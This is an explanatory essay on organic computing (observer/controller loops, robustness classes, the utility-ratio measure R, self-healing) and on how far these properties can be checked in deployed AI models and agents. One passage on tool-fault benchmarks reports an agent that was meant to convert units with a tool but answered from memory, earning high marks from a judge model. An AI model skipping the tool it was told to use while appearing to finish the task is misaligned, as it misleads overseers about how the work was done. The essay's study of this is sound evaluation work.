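# Organic computing and deployed AI models: which self-organising and self-healing properties can be checked

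## What organic computing is, and what can change in a deployed AI model

Organic computing is a branch of systems engineering that began in Germany in 2002. Its engineers build systems, such as networks of traffic lights or groups of robots, that withstand disturbances by adapting and organising themselves while they run. People can still overrule these systems. They run on ordinary silicon hardware and are called "organic" because of how they behave.

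Organic computing aims to build systems with properties such as robustness, self-healing and self-organisation. One can look for the same properties in a deployed AI model, meaning a trained model in use together with the software that serves it, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Such a model also encounters faults, strange inputs and attacks. Whether someone can check it for these properties depends on how the model was produced, which of its parts can change, and how much of it that person can see.

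### Origins

Two groups in Germany independently came up with the name "organic computing". The brain researcher Christoph von der Malsburg and colleagues held a symposium on the subject in Paderborn in November 2001. *Some Ideas about Organic Computing* (Wiskott, 2001) was a position statement for that symposium. A year later, the computer architecture group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computing society, met to predict how computer engineering would develop over the next five to ten years. Twenty people from universities and companies then wrote up the results for GI and its sister society ITG (Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer, 2017, *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*). Their position paper, *Organic Computing* (VDE/ITG/GI, 2003), defines an organic computer as a self-organising system that adapts dynamically to the needs of its surroundings. One of its examples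 is a factory in which robots form teams on the spot. If a robot fails or has too much to do, the system detects this and reassigns the tasks.

Von der Malsburg meant something more radical. In his view programmers could no longer keep up with the complexity of software by controlling it in detail, so the machine would have to organise its own insides. Von der Malsburg (2008), in *The Organic Future of Information Technology*, leaves people one job, the setting of goals, and tells them to "accept loss of insight" into the rest. This sits oddly with an article he had co-signed four years earlier. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004), in *Organic Computing*, wrote that the developer responsible for a self-organising system must keep both insight and means of control. They therefore wanted such systems to explain themselves, and gave the artificial neural network as an example of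 something that does not. Today's AI models are artificial neural networks, and the 2008 picture, with goals and examples from people and an inner structure that no programmer laid out, fits them rather well. (Von der Malsburg himself thought the neural networks of the time too narrow for the purpose.)

Funding went to the engineering strand, through a priority programme on organic computing that the German Research Foundation ran from 2005 to 2011. The programme had 18 projects and about two million euros a year, and its subjects ranged from traffic control to chip design. The community was still meeting in 2026. GI's *Call for Papers* invited work for an organic computing track at a conference in Mainz in March, and the programme of OC-DDC (2026), the field's doctoral colloquium, listed talks in Erlangen for June.

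### The aim is recovery

Tomforde and colleagues see self-organisation as a means of making systems resistant to internal and external disturbances. They call it a misconception to treat self-organisation as the goal of organic computing, as people often do and as the founding definition encourages. They also deny that organic systems generally perform better than conventional ones. An organic system should return to acceptable performance sooner after something goes wrong, but it need not be faster or make better decisions under normal conditions.

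The correction matters for testing a system because spontaneous order proves little unless performance recovers. A mechanism that restores performance in seconds is a success even if nothing in it organises itself. The first line of their definition accordingly leaves out self-organisation. It requires a technical system with sensors and actuators that adapts to current conditions and keeps improving its utility, a measure of how well the system serves its purpose.

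### The observer/controller

*Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) proposed the field's standard design, and *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) gives the fullest account of it. The design splits an organic system into two parts. The system under observation and control does the productive work, and the observer/controller sits above it, measures it, judges its state and intervenes when needed. In one application from the research programme, the productive part is the traffic lights at a crossroads and their timing plan. If the observer/controller stops, the lights keep switching, but their timing suits the traffic less well.

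The loop begins with a monitor, which samples chosen attributes at a set rate and writes every sample to a log file. At the crossroads, it records how many cars arrive, when they arrive, how fast they are going and the gaps between them. A preprocessor then picks out the relevant data and derives further quantities, such as a speed from two successive positions.

The next step is analysis, in which a set of detectors turns the many readings into a few numbers that describe the whole system, for instance whether its elements are clustering. Richter wants such a measure to have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and to be available while the system runs, because the controller has to act on it at once. A predictor uses the logged history to estimate the next state, which shortens the reaction time. Its methods have to beat two baselines that need very little computation, which assume either that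 nothing will change or that the last change will repeat.

An aggregator smooths out noise and sends the controller a situation report, which is a short list of current, past and predicted values. The controller has a table of rules, each of which pairs a situation C<sub>i</sub> with an action A<sub>i</sub> and has a fitness value F<sub>i</sub> that measures how well the action has worked so far. The controller picks the matching rule with the highest fitness value and applies its action, such as a longer green phase on the northern approach.

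The last step is to record the result. After a delay Δt, the observer measures again, the controller stores the action with the situation that followed, and F<sub>i</sub> goes up or down. Without the delay, the controller would add new corrections before earlier ones had taken effect, and overshoot.

When no rule matches, a second level of the controller generates a new one and tests it in a simulation before the real system uses it, because a bad experiment at a live crossroads could disrupt traffic. A simulation always simplifies, so the action that works best in it may not work best on the street. The first level therefore keeps adjusting the rule's fitness from real results.

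Every quantity in this loop has a meaning that an engineer gave it. This remains true as the loop learns, because learning changes only the set of rules or their fitness, and a person can read each rule's condition and action. It is only partly true of organic systems in general. Richter leaves the learning method open and lists artificial neural networks among the candidates. If the controller uses a neural network, the situation report and the action still have assigned meanings, but the steps between them do not. Some organic systems also have no identifiable controller. In *08141 Abstracts Collection* (Bellman, Hinchey and colleagues, 2008), a record of a seminar on the field, Peter Dittrich asks where the controller is in such designs and how anyone can tell it what they want.

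### Autonomic computing and the human role

IBM had started a related project, autonomic computing, slightly earlier. In October 2001 the company warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described IBM's proposed solution, data centres that manage themselves. An autonomic manager repeatedly monitors a managed element, such as a database or a server, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it. These four steps use a shared store of knowledge.

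Richter credits this cycle as a source of inspiration, and the two loops match closely. Monitoring covers the collection of raw data; analysis covers preprocessing, the detectors and the prediction; planning is the choice of action. The observer/controller adds more detail about learning, especially the scored record of past actions and the simulation for trying out new ones. The IBM cycle has had more influence, and *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (2026), on the management of computing resources from small devices to the cloud, still uses it as the reference, now with language models as the controller. Those language models regulate computing resources, which is easy to confuse with regulating the models themselves.

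Schmeck (2008) writes in *Organic Computing* that autonomic computing removes human users from the control loop, while organic computing stresses interaction with them. This overstates how far IBM's autonomic computing excludes people. In Kephart and Chess's account, administrators set the goals and policies. They expect automation to arrive in stages, in which software first gathers information for human decisions, then makes suggestions, and only later makes the lower-level decisions itself. If their diagnostic component finds no known patch for a fault, it alerts a programmer.

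Organic computing and IBM's approach still differ in how far below the level of goals a person may intervene while the system is running. Richter rules out fully autonomous systems because the developer must always be able to guarantee human control in case unexpected behaviour emerges. Organic computing treats the degree of autonomy, the share of control decisions made inside the system, as something to set deliberately. Von der Malsburg, who has people only set goals, is closer to IBM on this point than to the field that shares his term.

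### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Layers of these units turn an input into an output, and the intermediate values are called activations.

Nobody types in the weights. They start out random, and training moves them. A language model in training gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. This list of slopes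 is the gradient. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the step size. With a single weight one can do it by hand. Take a network that multiplies its input by w = 2, give it the input 3, and suppose the right answer is 9. The output is 6 and the squared error is 9. The slope of that error is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so with a step size of 0.01 the weight rises to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05. Large models do this for billions of weights at once, over and over. Later rounds of training may score whole answers instead of single tokens, but they too adjust the weights along a gradient.

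The loss depends on the output alone. Nothing in the procedure ties an activation in the middle of the network to a quantity with a name, and a little algebra shows how loose the tie is. Write a network with one hidden layer as y = W₂ f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f is the fixed function, which acts on each unit separately. Now shuffle the hidden units with a permutation P and rearrange the weights on both sides to match:

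(W₂Pᵀ) f(P W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

These arrangements all give the same output for any given input, and therefore the same loss. Training therefore doesn't favor one over another, and two runs from different random starts will generally put different things in the same position. At the crossroads, by contrast, the cars-per-minute field holds that figure because an engineer wired it to a detector.

Activations may still carry meaning, and researchers can sometimes find it afterwards by experiment. But they can be wrong about what an activation represents, whereas an engineer reading a labelled sensor knows what it was supposed to measure, even if it is broken. This is the main difference between the two kinds of system, both of which learn.

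### Where a deployed model can change

When someone reports that a model "adapted" or "recovered", the report may refer to any of four things.

In most deployed models, the weights stay fixed between updates, however many people use the model. A system that kept training on its traffic would change its own weights while running.

Each input produces its own activations, so a model can pick up a pattern from three examples in a prompt, or correct a mistake from two paragraphs earlier, without any change to its weights. The serving software stores some intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The adaptation is lost once the text is removed from the input and its results are removed from the cache. The software also commonly draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two different answers to the same question don't necessarily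 mean that anything has changed.

A deployed model runs inside a large software system. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares this system to a computer in which the model is the processor, the KV cache is fast memory, context management (which selects the text the model processes) is virtual memory, an agent runtime is the operating system, and a tool bus handles input and output. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, depend on this surrounding software. *AgentSight* (2025) divides a typical agent into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and stored state. Changes in the surrounding software can last for months and can alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. For example, if an agent saves a note about a failed command and the software adds it to tomorrow's prompt, the agent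 will behave differently tomorrow.

Developers can also release updates, such as new weights, a rewritten standing instruction or a different filter. These alter the same weights and software, but they happen only after a team of people notices a fault, decides on a remedy and ships it.

Organic computing reserves the prefix "self-" for changes that a system makes by itself while it runs, whether to its settings or, in self-organisation, to its components and their connections. A developer's patch for a fault that users reported is a repair. It is self-healing only if the company's staff are counted as part of the system, and by that standard any product that its maker repairs is self-healing. A retry routine in the agent's control loop qualifies more easily, provided that the system is defined as the model together with its software. The routine is then evidence only about that combination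 and not about the network alone.

### Four conditions for a check

Schmeck complained in 2008 that words like robustness, autonomy and trust needed quantitative measures before anyone could judge progress. His slides supply most of what a check requires. Evaluation criteria assign numbers to each state of the system; at the crossroads, these are the delay and the number of stops. A system counts as robust only with respect to a specified set D of disturbances. The user sets a threshold that determines which states are good enough, and those states make up the acceptance space.

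Testing a controller also requires a baseline run without one, as in Richter's thesis. His main test case was a simulation of chickens in a cage, which crowd together and sometimes kill one another. The observer computed a measure of crowding from the birds' positions, and the controller could respond with noise of varying length and intensity. Richter judged the result by the number of dead chickens, typically after 10,000 time steps. Before he tested any controller, he ran the simulation with none. Without that run, a low death count might only mean that few chickens would have died anyway.

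So a check needs:

- a measurable quantity;
- a named set of disturbances;
- a threshold fixed beforehand;
- a comparison run without the mechanism.

Suppose a company states that its AI agent recovers from faulty tools. The quantity measured could be the share of 500 fixed tasks that the agent completes, and the disturbance could be an error on every tenth tool call. The threshold, written down before the test, might be nine tenths of the undisturbed score. For the comparison, the testers run the same tasks with the same errors but switch off the recovery routine. If the agent passes both times, it is robust against this disturbance, but it did not need the routine to pass.

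The claim becomes hard to refute if any one of the conditions is missing. If the disturbances aren't named, any failure can be blamed on a disturbance the claim wasn't meant to cover. A threshold chosen after the test tends to be just below the system's score. The comparison run is the hard condition to meet for AI models, because it requires turning the mechanism off. An organic system is built to keep running when its observer/controller stops, but a capacity that gradient training has spread across a network has no built-in way to be turned off.

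### Levels of access

How many of these conditions a tester can meet depends on what the tester can see. Most people can see only the outputs, which is enough to measure a score, introduce disturbances through the input and compare the result with a threshold. But small changes in the score are hard to interpret. With 500 tasks and a true success rate of 80 per cent, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 1.8 percentage points (one standard error, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), so a drop of a point or two could be due to chance. Outputs also don't show which of the four places has changed, because new weights, an edited instruction and a stale note in the agent's memory can all produce the same worse answer.

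Output probabilities can show a change in a model before its answers change. Two versions of a model may both answer "Paris", one with a probability of 0.97 and the other with 0.55. The second version is much closer to giving a different answer. These figures are the probabilities each version assigns to its next token, which are not in themselves the chance that the answer is true.

A tester with access to a model's activations and weights can do far more. A checksum shows whether the weights have changed. The tester can also record activations during a disturbance, or remove a component and run the task again. Removing a component is the closest equivalent to a comparison run inside a network. Anyone can run these tests on a model whose weights are free to download, but testing a closed model this way usually requires the developer's permission. A downloaded model is also only the network,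 without the filters, memory and tools of a commercial service.

Companies that run such services collect other kinds of measurements. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists the delay of each request, the number of tokens per second, memory use and the behaviour of the KV cache, along with a log of control actions, and recommends them for diagnosis and for rolling back unsafe behaviour. Like the measurements at the crossroads, these quantities have assigned meanings, and ordinary control loops can work with them. Most of them measure how the service delivers answers, and a quick, stable service can still give wrong ones.

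Finally, update records show what the developer changed and on which day. None of the other kinds of access automatically includes them. A researcher may have a complete copy of the weights and still not know what a hosted version of the same model was running last week. When a score falls and rises again a few days later, these records are often the only way to tell whether the system recovered by itself or somebody fixed it.

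## Robustness: how far performance falls and how fast it returns

Robustness in organic computing concerns how far a system's utility falls after a disturbance and how long it takes to recover. Hartmut Schmeck and colleagues sorted the possible outcomes into classes, and a later group combined the fall and the recovery into a single number.

### Target, acceptance and survival space

Schmeck represents each possible state of a system as a point in a state space, which the user's goals and thresholds divide into regions. For example, the owner of a hypothetical chatbot service that runs on ten servers measures the share of requests that get a reply within two seconds.

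- The target space contains the states that fully meet the goals. The owner wants 99 per cent or more.
- The acceptance space contains every state that is good enough, here 95 per cent or more, so the target space lies inside it.
- The survival space also takes in worse states from which control can still lead back to an acceptable one. With four servers down the share might be 60 per cent, but spare servers stand ready.

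A system outside the survival space is in a dead zone, where its defects cannot be repaired. The chatbot would be in the dead zone if somebody erased every copy of its weights.

A disturbance changes the system's state. Schmeck's terms depend on the new state and how the system recovers from it, and each term holds only for a stated set of disturbances.

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
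| Robust | A system in the acceptance space stays there | One server crashes. The other nine have capacity to spare, and the share slips from 99% to 96% |
| Adaptable | The system may leave the acceptance space, but outside control can bring it back | Four servers crash, the share drops to 60%, and an engineer starts the spares |
| Adaptive | The system may leave the acceptance space, but it gets back without outside control | Four servers crash, and the serving software starts the spares |
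| Flexible | The system copes when the user changes the goals | The owner cuts the limit from two seconds to one, and the software spreads the requests over more servers |

Flexibility differs from the other properties because the goal changes while the system's state stays the same. Goller and Tomforde (2023), in *A Quantification Approach for Transferability in Lifelike Computing Systems*, describe it as how well a system can react to changing goal functions.

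These classes do not depend on how long recovery takes. A chatbot service that restarts its servers in ten seconds and one that needs ten weeks are both classed as adaptive, even though a ten-week outage would drive customers away.

### Putting a number on the loss

Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Robustness*, bring time in by plotting utility U(t) against a baseline, which is the utility the system would have had without the disturbance. The lost utility D is the area between the two curves while the disturbance lasts:

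D = ∫ (U<sub>baseline</sub>(t) − U(t)) dt

Robustness R is the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the baseline, over the same period:

R = ∫ U(t) dt / ∫ U<sub>baseline</sub>(t) dt

If A is the baseline area, then R = 1 − D/A. A system that loses no utility has an R of 100 per cent. One that runs at half its normal utility throughout has an R of 50 per cent, and so does one that stops completely for half the time and works normally for the rest. In rare cases R exceeds 100 per cent, because the disturbance moves the system out of a mediocre setting it was stuck in.

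*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) uses the same ratio outside organic computing, as a general measure of resilience in engineering.

The baseline can be the target utility, the acceptance threshold or a reference run. Kantert and colleagues used a reference run for a simulated grid in which agents compute jobs for one another. They let 100 selfish agents join 100 well-behaved ones, and also ran the same simulation without the selfish agents. Comparing the two runs shows how much the attack reduced performance, but not how much the defence helped.

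In the grid, R also varied with the disturbance. When the intruders accepted work and then abandoned 80 per cent of it, R was about 73 per cent. When they refused all work from the start, the others detected and isolated them sooner, and R was about 97 per cent. The formula has no term for the strength of a disturbance, which Kantert and colleagues concede is often hard to quantify. Two values of R are therefore comparable only if both systems faced the same disturbance.

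### Passive and active robustness

Kantert and colleagues use the term passive robustness for resistance that comes from a system's fixed build, such as that of a tower that bends in the wind and stays bent until the wind drops. Active robustness comes from a mechanism that detects the deviation and counteracts it while the disturbance is still going on. A deployed model has both. Its passive robustness may include handling spelling mistakes with fixed weights, because the training text contained many of them. Its active robustness includes any routine in the surrounding software that detects a failed tool call and repeats it.

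The steepness and depth of the fall in the utility curve indicate passive robustness, and the climb back indicates active robustness. Kantert and colleagues distinguish four patterns, according to whether utility returns above the acceptance threshold during the disturbance and how it changes after the disturbance ends.

| Pattern | During the disturbance | Afterwards | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
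| 1a | Recovers to an acceptable level | Returns to the target | Strongly robust |
| 1b | Recovers to an acceptable level | Stays at that level | Weakly robust |
| 2a | Stays down | Returns to the earlier level | Partially robust |
| 2b | Stays down | Stays down | Not robust |

The names conflict with Schmeck's. In his terms, a strongly robust system never leaves the target space if it starts in that space, and never leaves the acceptance space if it starts in that one. A system with pattern 1a may leave both, and Schmeck would call it adaptive if it returns without outside help.

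The tower shows pattern 2a. Patterns 1a and 1b suggest a mechanism is at work but don't prove it, since a disturbance can also weaken by itself, for example if attackers lose interest or a faulty supplier fixes its data.

Kantert and colleagues calculate a separate long-term R for the period from the end of the disturbance until utility returns to the target. If utility never returns to the target, they use the ratio at which it settles. They warn against comparing the two sorts of value.

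### A sensor network under attack

Their most instructive case is a simulated network of battery-powered sensors. Most sensors are too far from the collecting station to reach it directly, so they pass their data packets to a neighbour, which passes them on. The utility is the share of packets that arrive, normally close to 1. An attack begins at time step 160, when some nodes start to misbehave, and ends at step 340.

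Kantert and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the neighbour. Standard routing uses each neighbour's rank in the network. Trust routing also rates how reliably each neighbour has behaved, and isolates the unreliable ones. A variant of trust routing occasionally gives isolated neighbours a second chance.

With standard routing the delivery rate fell to about 30 per cent and recovered only after the attack. With the other two, it climbed back to nearly 100 per cent while the attack was still running. The lost utility was 112, 13.7 and 17.9. Kantert and colleagues use a baseline area of 160, so the results should be:

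- standard routing: (160 − 112) / 160 = 30 per cent;
- trust routing: (160 − 13.7) / 160 = 91 per cent;
- trust routing with second chances: (160 − 17.9) / 160 = 89 per cent.

Kantert and colleagues report 70 per cent for standard routing, but their own figures give 30 per cent. Seventy per cent is the share of utility that the network lost (112 / 160). The baseline area of 160 is also odd, because an attack from step 160 to step 340 lasts 180 steps. With a baseline of 180, the three values become 38, 92 and 90 per cent, so their order doesn't change and standard routing is still far below 70.

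The network's second goal is to send as few packets as possible, because sending them drains the batteries. On this goal the ranking reverses. After the attack, standard routing immediately returns to its earlier traffic and loses practically nothing. Trust routing with second chances needs some time to return. Trust routing without second chances never returns, because it keeps using the longer routes it chose to avoid the bad nodes, even after those nodes have stopped misbehaving.

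However, part of standard routing's battery saving is worthless because it comes from failing to deliver packets. Its traffic drops during the attack, since packets lost early need no forwarding. Kantert and colleagues prefer the variant with second chances when they consider both goals, but they leave open how to combine the two goals into one number.

The packet count also shows a weakness in R, which means little unless the packet rate chosen as zero utility is meaningful for the network. R needs a utility that rises as performance improves, so Kantert and colleagues subtract the packets sent per second from 120. In normal operation the network sends 77, which gives a baseline utility of 43. Trust routing settles at 105, which gives 15, or 35 per cent of the baseline. Subtracting from 200 instead would have given the same network 95 / 123, or 77 per cent.

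### A model service in invented numbers

Suppose a company tests its AI model every day on a fixed set of questions and normally gets a score of 0.90. Then a supplier changes the format of the documents that the model reads. The score falls to 0.72 for ten days and stands at 0.85 for the next five. All these numbers are invented. Over the fifteen days:

- baseline area: 15 × 0.90 = 13.5;
- actual area: 10 × 0.72 + 5 × 0.85 = 11.45;
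- R = 11.45 / 13.5, or about 85 per cent.

The lost utility is 2.05. A total outage of about two days and seven hours, with perfect service for the rest of the period, would lose the same amount and get the same R. These are very different events for a user who has to file a tax return that week. *6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, illustrates the same problem with two different recovery curves of equal area.

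One remedy is to score the failure and recovery phases separately, as *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) does. The invented service then scores 80 per cent for the first ten days and 94 per cent for the next five, while the outage scores 0 per cent and then 100 per cent.

R also depends on the zero point. If the test questions offer four possible answers, guessing scores 0.25, and a model at that level is useless. Measured from 0.25, R drops from 85 to 79 per cent. The length of the period matters even more. If the score returns to 0.90 on day 16, the company can raise R from 85 to 92 per cent by reporting it over thirty days.

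If a different fault cuts off 5 per cent of users completely while everyone else gets normal service, average utility is 95 per cent of the baseline, so R is 95 per cent. By this measure the company has done better than with the format change, even though one user in twenty has no service. Those users may all have something in common, such as a language or an old type of phone, which the average would not show.

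The company can avoid this by calculating R for each group and reporting the lowest value, which is 0 here. If it wants one number for all groups, it can take the harmonic mean, which *Learning Incentive Structures* uses to combine several indicators so that a poor one weighs heavily. If the worst-served 5 per cent still get a tenth of their normal service, the ordinary average is 95.5 per cent, while the harmonic mean, weighted by group size, is 1 / (0.95 / 1 + 0.05 / 0.1), or about 69 per cent. Both methods require someone to know which groups to measure.

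### Utility without labels

In the sensor network, the utility is the number of packets that arrive. Nobody can count a deployed chatbot's correct answers in the same way, because most live requests have no recorded right answer. The fixed questions in the invented example avoid this problem, but they measure performance only on those questions. If a disturbance worsens answers about Portuguese tax law, a test with no questions on that subject won't show the drop.

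Operators can fall back on proxies, such as users' ratings, the share of conversations that users abandon, or marks from another AI model that acts as a judge. A proxy can stay high while the service gets worse. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, where they deliberately broke the tools that AI agents rely on and had a judge model mark the results out of 10. One agent was supposed to convert units with a tool but did all the conversions from memory. It got 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. When the researchers stopped giving credit for fulfilment to runs with very low marks for tool use, the average fall under faults grew from 58 to 63 per cent, which showed that the looser measure of utility had made the agents look more robust than they were.

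Calculating R also requires knowing when the disturbance starts and ends. Kantert and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed disturbance length, and therefore a disturbance that someone can observe. An attack in a simulation starts at an exact step, but drift in the questions people ask a chatbot may have no exact start. Even a sudden fault can go unnoticed for a while. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of such incidents at Microsoft.

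A wrong date usually makes the system look more robust than it is. If the team in the invented example thinks the trouble began on day 6, it leaves out five of the worst days and gets an R of 87 per cent instead of 85. Slow drift can distort the measurement more, because the baseline may come from a time when the score had already begun to fall.

### Whether anything reacted

A system can have a high R even if nothing in it reacts. In Kantert and colleagues' traffic simulation, lights on a fixed timetable had an R of 75 per cent when a road was blocked, because most of the network was unaffected. A model that scores 0.90 on clean text and 0.81 on misspelled text similarly has an R of 90 per cent for as long as the misspellings last, and its robustness may be wholly passive.

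Goller and Tomforde instead look for adaptation in a system's settings. They assume that an observer can see these settings but not how the system decides to adapt, so they track the settings over time and look for unusual changes. This requires read access to the settings, and most of their measures also require each setting to mean the same thing in every part of the system. The software around a model can meet these requirements, since it has settings such as the number of servers or the maximum length of a request. The method suits the network itself less well, because the weights stay fixed and the activations change with every input, whether or not there is a fault.

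In a commercial service, the reaction often comes from staff. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 in a large Microsoft service that runs language models. Automatic checks detected about 74 per cent of them. The repairs were much less automatic:

| What ended the incident | Incidents |
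|---|---|
| Staff changed code or settings, added capacity or deleted a deployment | 60 |
| A partly automatic restart or rerouting of traffic | 21 |
| Nobody intervened; staff only watched | 75 |

In April, a quarter of the incidents lasted more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and in May a quarter lasted more than about 49 hours.

The 60 incidents that staff resolved make the service adaptable in Schmeck's sense, unless one counts the staff as part of it. The 75 are harder to classify because Ranganathan and colleagues put transient incidents and incidents that healed themselves into one category. Only the faults that the service itself removed show active robustness. An R calculated from these incidents would mix both kinds of recovery with the work of the engineers on call. The incidents also mostly concern whether the service answered at all. About 74 per cent of them showed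 up as a general server error, so a high R would be weak evidence that the answers were right.

### Agents whose tools fail

Few tests of language models measure both the drop in performance and the recovery. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reviews eight widely used agent benchmarks and finds that none isolates recovery by controlling the type of fault, how long it persists and the alternative routes available.

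*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It gave agents office tasks such as renewing a subscription, and ran each trial twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost acknowledgement. The payment server charges the customer, but the agent receives only an error instead of the confirmation. If the agent simply tries again, the customer pays twice.

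Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 trials, or 83.5 per cent. With the fault, they succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406, or 46.7 per cent. This recovery rate excludes trials that failed without the fault, because counting them would make an agent that couldn't do the task seem bad at recovery. On one storage task, no agent succeeded even without a fault, so the recovery rate for that task is undefined.

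The main experiment used two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are much less capable than the best models of 2026. Sah and colleagues also found the gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The paper's most useful result is that simple retrying duplicated an action in 53.3 per cent of trials. Retrying is a plain case of active robustness, since the software detects an error and acts on it. It duplicated the action in every trial on five of the twelve tasks, which had no server-side block on duplicates. A test that checked only whether the subscription was active at the end would have counted these double payments as recoveries.

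A better method attached a unique key to each request, so that a server could recognise a request it had already carried out. This raised the recovery rate for subscription renewals from 40 to 100 per cent, but the average gain over all tasks, about 11 percentage points, was too uneven to be statistically reliable. The method depended on the payment server checking the key, and that server is outside both the model and the agent's own software. Every method in the main experiment reacts to the error in some way, so the experiment compares mechanisms with one another but not with an agent that does nothing.

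Iannillo and colleagues come closer to measuring R. They placed a program between agents and their tools that could return errors or falsify, delay or withhold results. To make the faults realistic, they based the mix on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, so the agents kept about 40 per cent of their normal score. Iannillo and colleagues call this proportion a resilience ratio.

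The ratio resembles R but does not measure time, because each task is scored only once, at the end. The tools also rarely became available again after failing. About 91 per cent of the fault mix was permanent, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. The three software frameworks in the test reacted to faults differently. One usually switched to another tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools and wrote an answer. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how agents manage without a tool, but almost none about whether they resume normal work when it returns.

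It also compared the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of the same open-weight model (parameters are roughly the model's weights). The larger version did not keep a larger share of its normal score. The margin of error is wide enough that either version could have a modest advantage, so this is only weak evidence that size doesn't help, and it isn't evidence about other model families.

A single mark at the end of a task can hide a recovery or a missed chance to recover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a final pass or fail doesn't show when a run became unrecoverable, and that any claim about recovery has to state when the fault occurred and under what conditions. A test that stops at the first faulty output can also miss a recovery. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), hardware faults made agents produce malformed tool calls.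 Depending on the model, the agents still completed the task in 3.3 to 25.9 per cent of these cases, for instance because they noticed that the intended change hadn't happened and issued a corrected call.

Some measures of recovery omit the level of performance. Certain benchmarks restart an agent partway through a failed task, try several possible next actions and check whether repeated tests pick the same winner. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, proved that such agreement can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the tester tries each once. The first wins outright with a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the second with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and otherwise they tie. If the success probabilities are instead 0.2 and 0.1, the first wins with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the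 second with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the same as before. Xu and colleagues show that the two cases still match however often the tester repeats the trial. If every action always fails, the actions always tie, and the agent gets a perfect stability score even though it never recovers.

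## Self-healing after internal damage

A system's score can stay high after damage for several reasons, and self-healing is only one of them. Tomforde and colleagues define self-healing as the ability to detect, diagnose and repair failures, which includes finding where in the hardware or software the failure lies. A self-healing system therefore detects a fault, locates it and repairs it from within. A chatbot service that runs on several servers could survive a fault in four ways:

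| Arrangement | Detects the fault | Locates it | Repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: two servers process every request, and the user gets whichever reply arrives first | No | No | No |
| Restarting: a script restarts every server at three each morning | No | No | Sometimes |
| Outside repair: an engineer finds a broken disk and replaces it | A person does | A person does | A person does |
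| Self-healing: software notices that server 4 has stopped responding and starts a replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When one server in the redundant pair fails, users notice nothing, but the system doesn't detect the loss, and the next failure stops the service. To show healing, a tester therefore needs evidence of the three steps: a signal that appears only after the damage, a record of which part failed, and a change that stays in place afterwards.

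### A hormone system for processors

Brinkschulte, Pacher and von Renteln, in *An Artificial Hormone System for Self-Organizing Real-Time Task Allocation in Organic Middleware*, describe software that meets this definition. It distributes tasks among networked processors, and it has no central manager whose failure would stop everything. The processors exchange short messages called hormones. An eager value expresses how well a processor can run a given task, a suppressor lowers that value, and an accelerator raises it. For each task, a processor calculates:

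modified eager value = own eager value − suppressors received + accelerators received

Every processor then repeats the same loop:

1. It sends its modified eager values to all the others and waits for theirs.
2. If it has the highest value for a task, it takes that task. A fixed rule, such as the processor's position in the grid, settles ties.
3. While it runs the task, it keeps sending suppressors to the others so that none of them takes the same task. It also sends accelerators for related tasks to its neighbours, which brings tasks that communicate a lot closer together.
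4. It discards any hormone that the sender has not renewed within a set time.

Suppose processors A, B and C have eager values of 10, 7 and 5 for reading a brake sensor. A takes the task and sends a suppressor of 10, which leaves B at −3 and C at −5. Then A crashes and stops sending hormones. When A's last suppressor expires, B returns to 7 and C to 5, so B takes over the task.

The expiry reveals the failure, the missing hormone shows which task has lost its processor, and the takeover restores the function. Processor A stays broken. The other processors can't distinguish a crash from a cut cable, but the remedy is the same for both.

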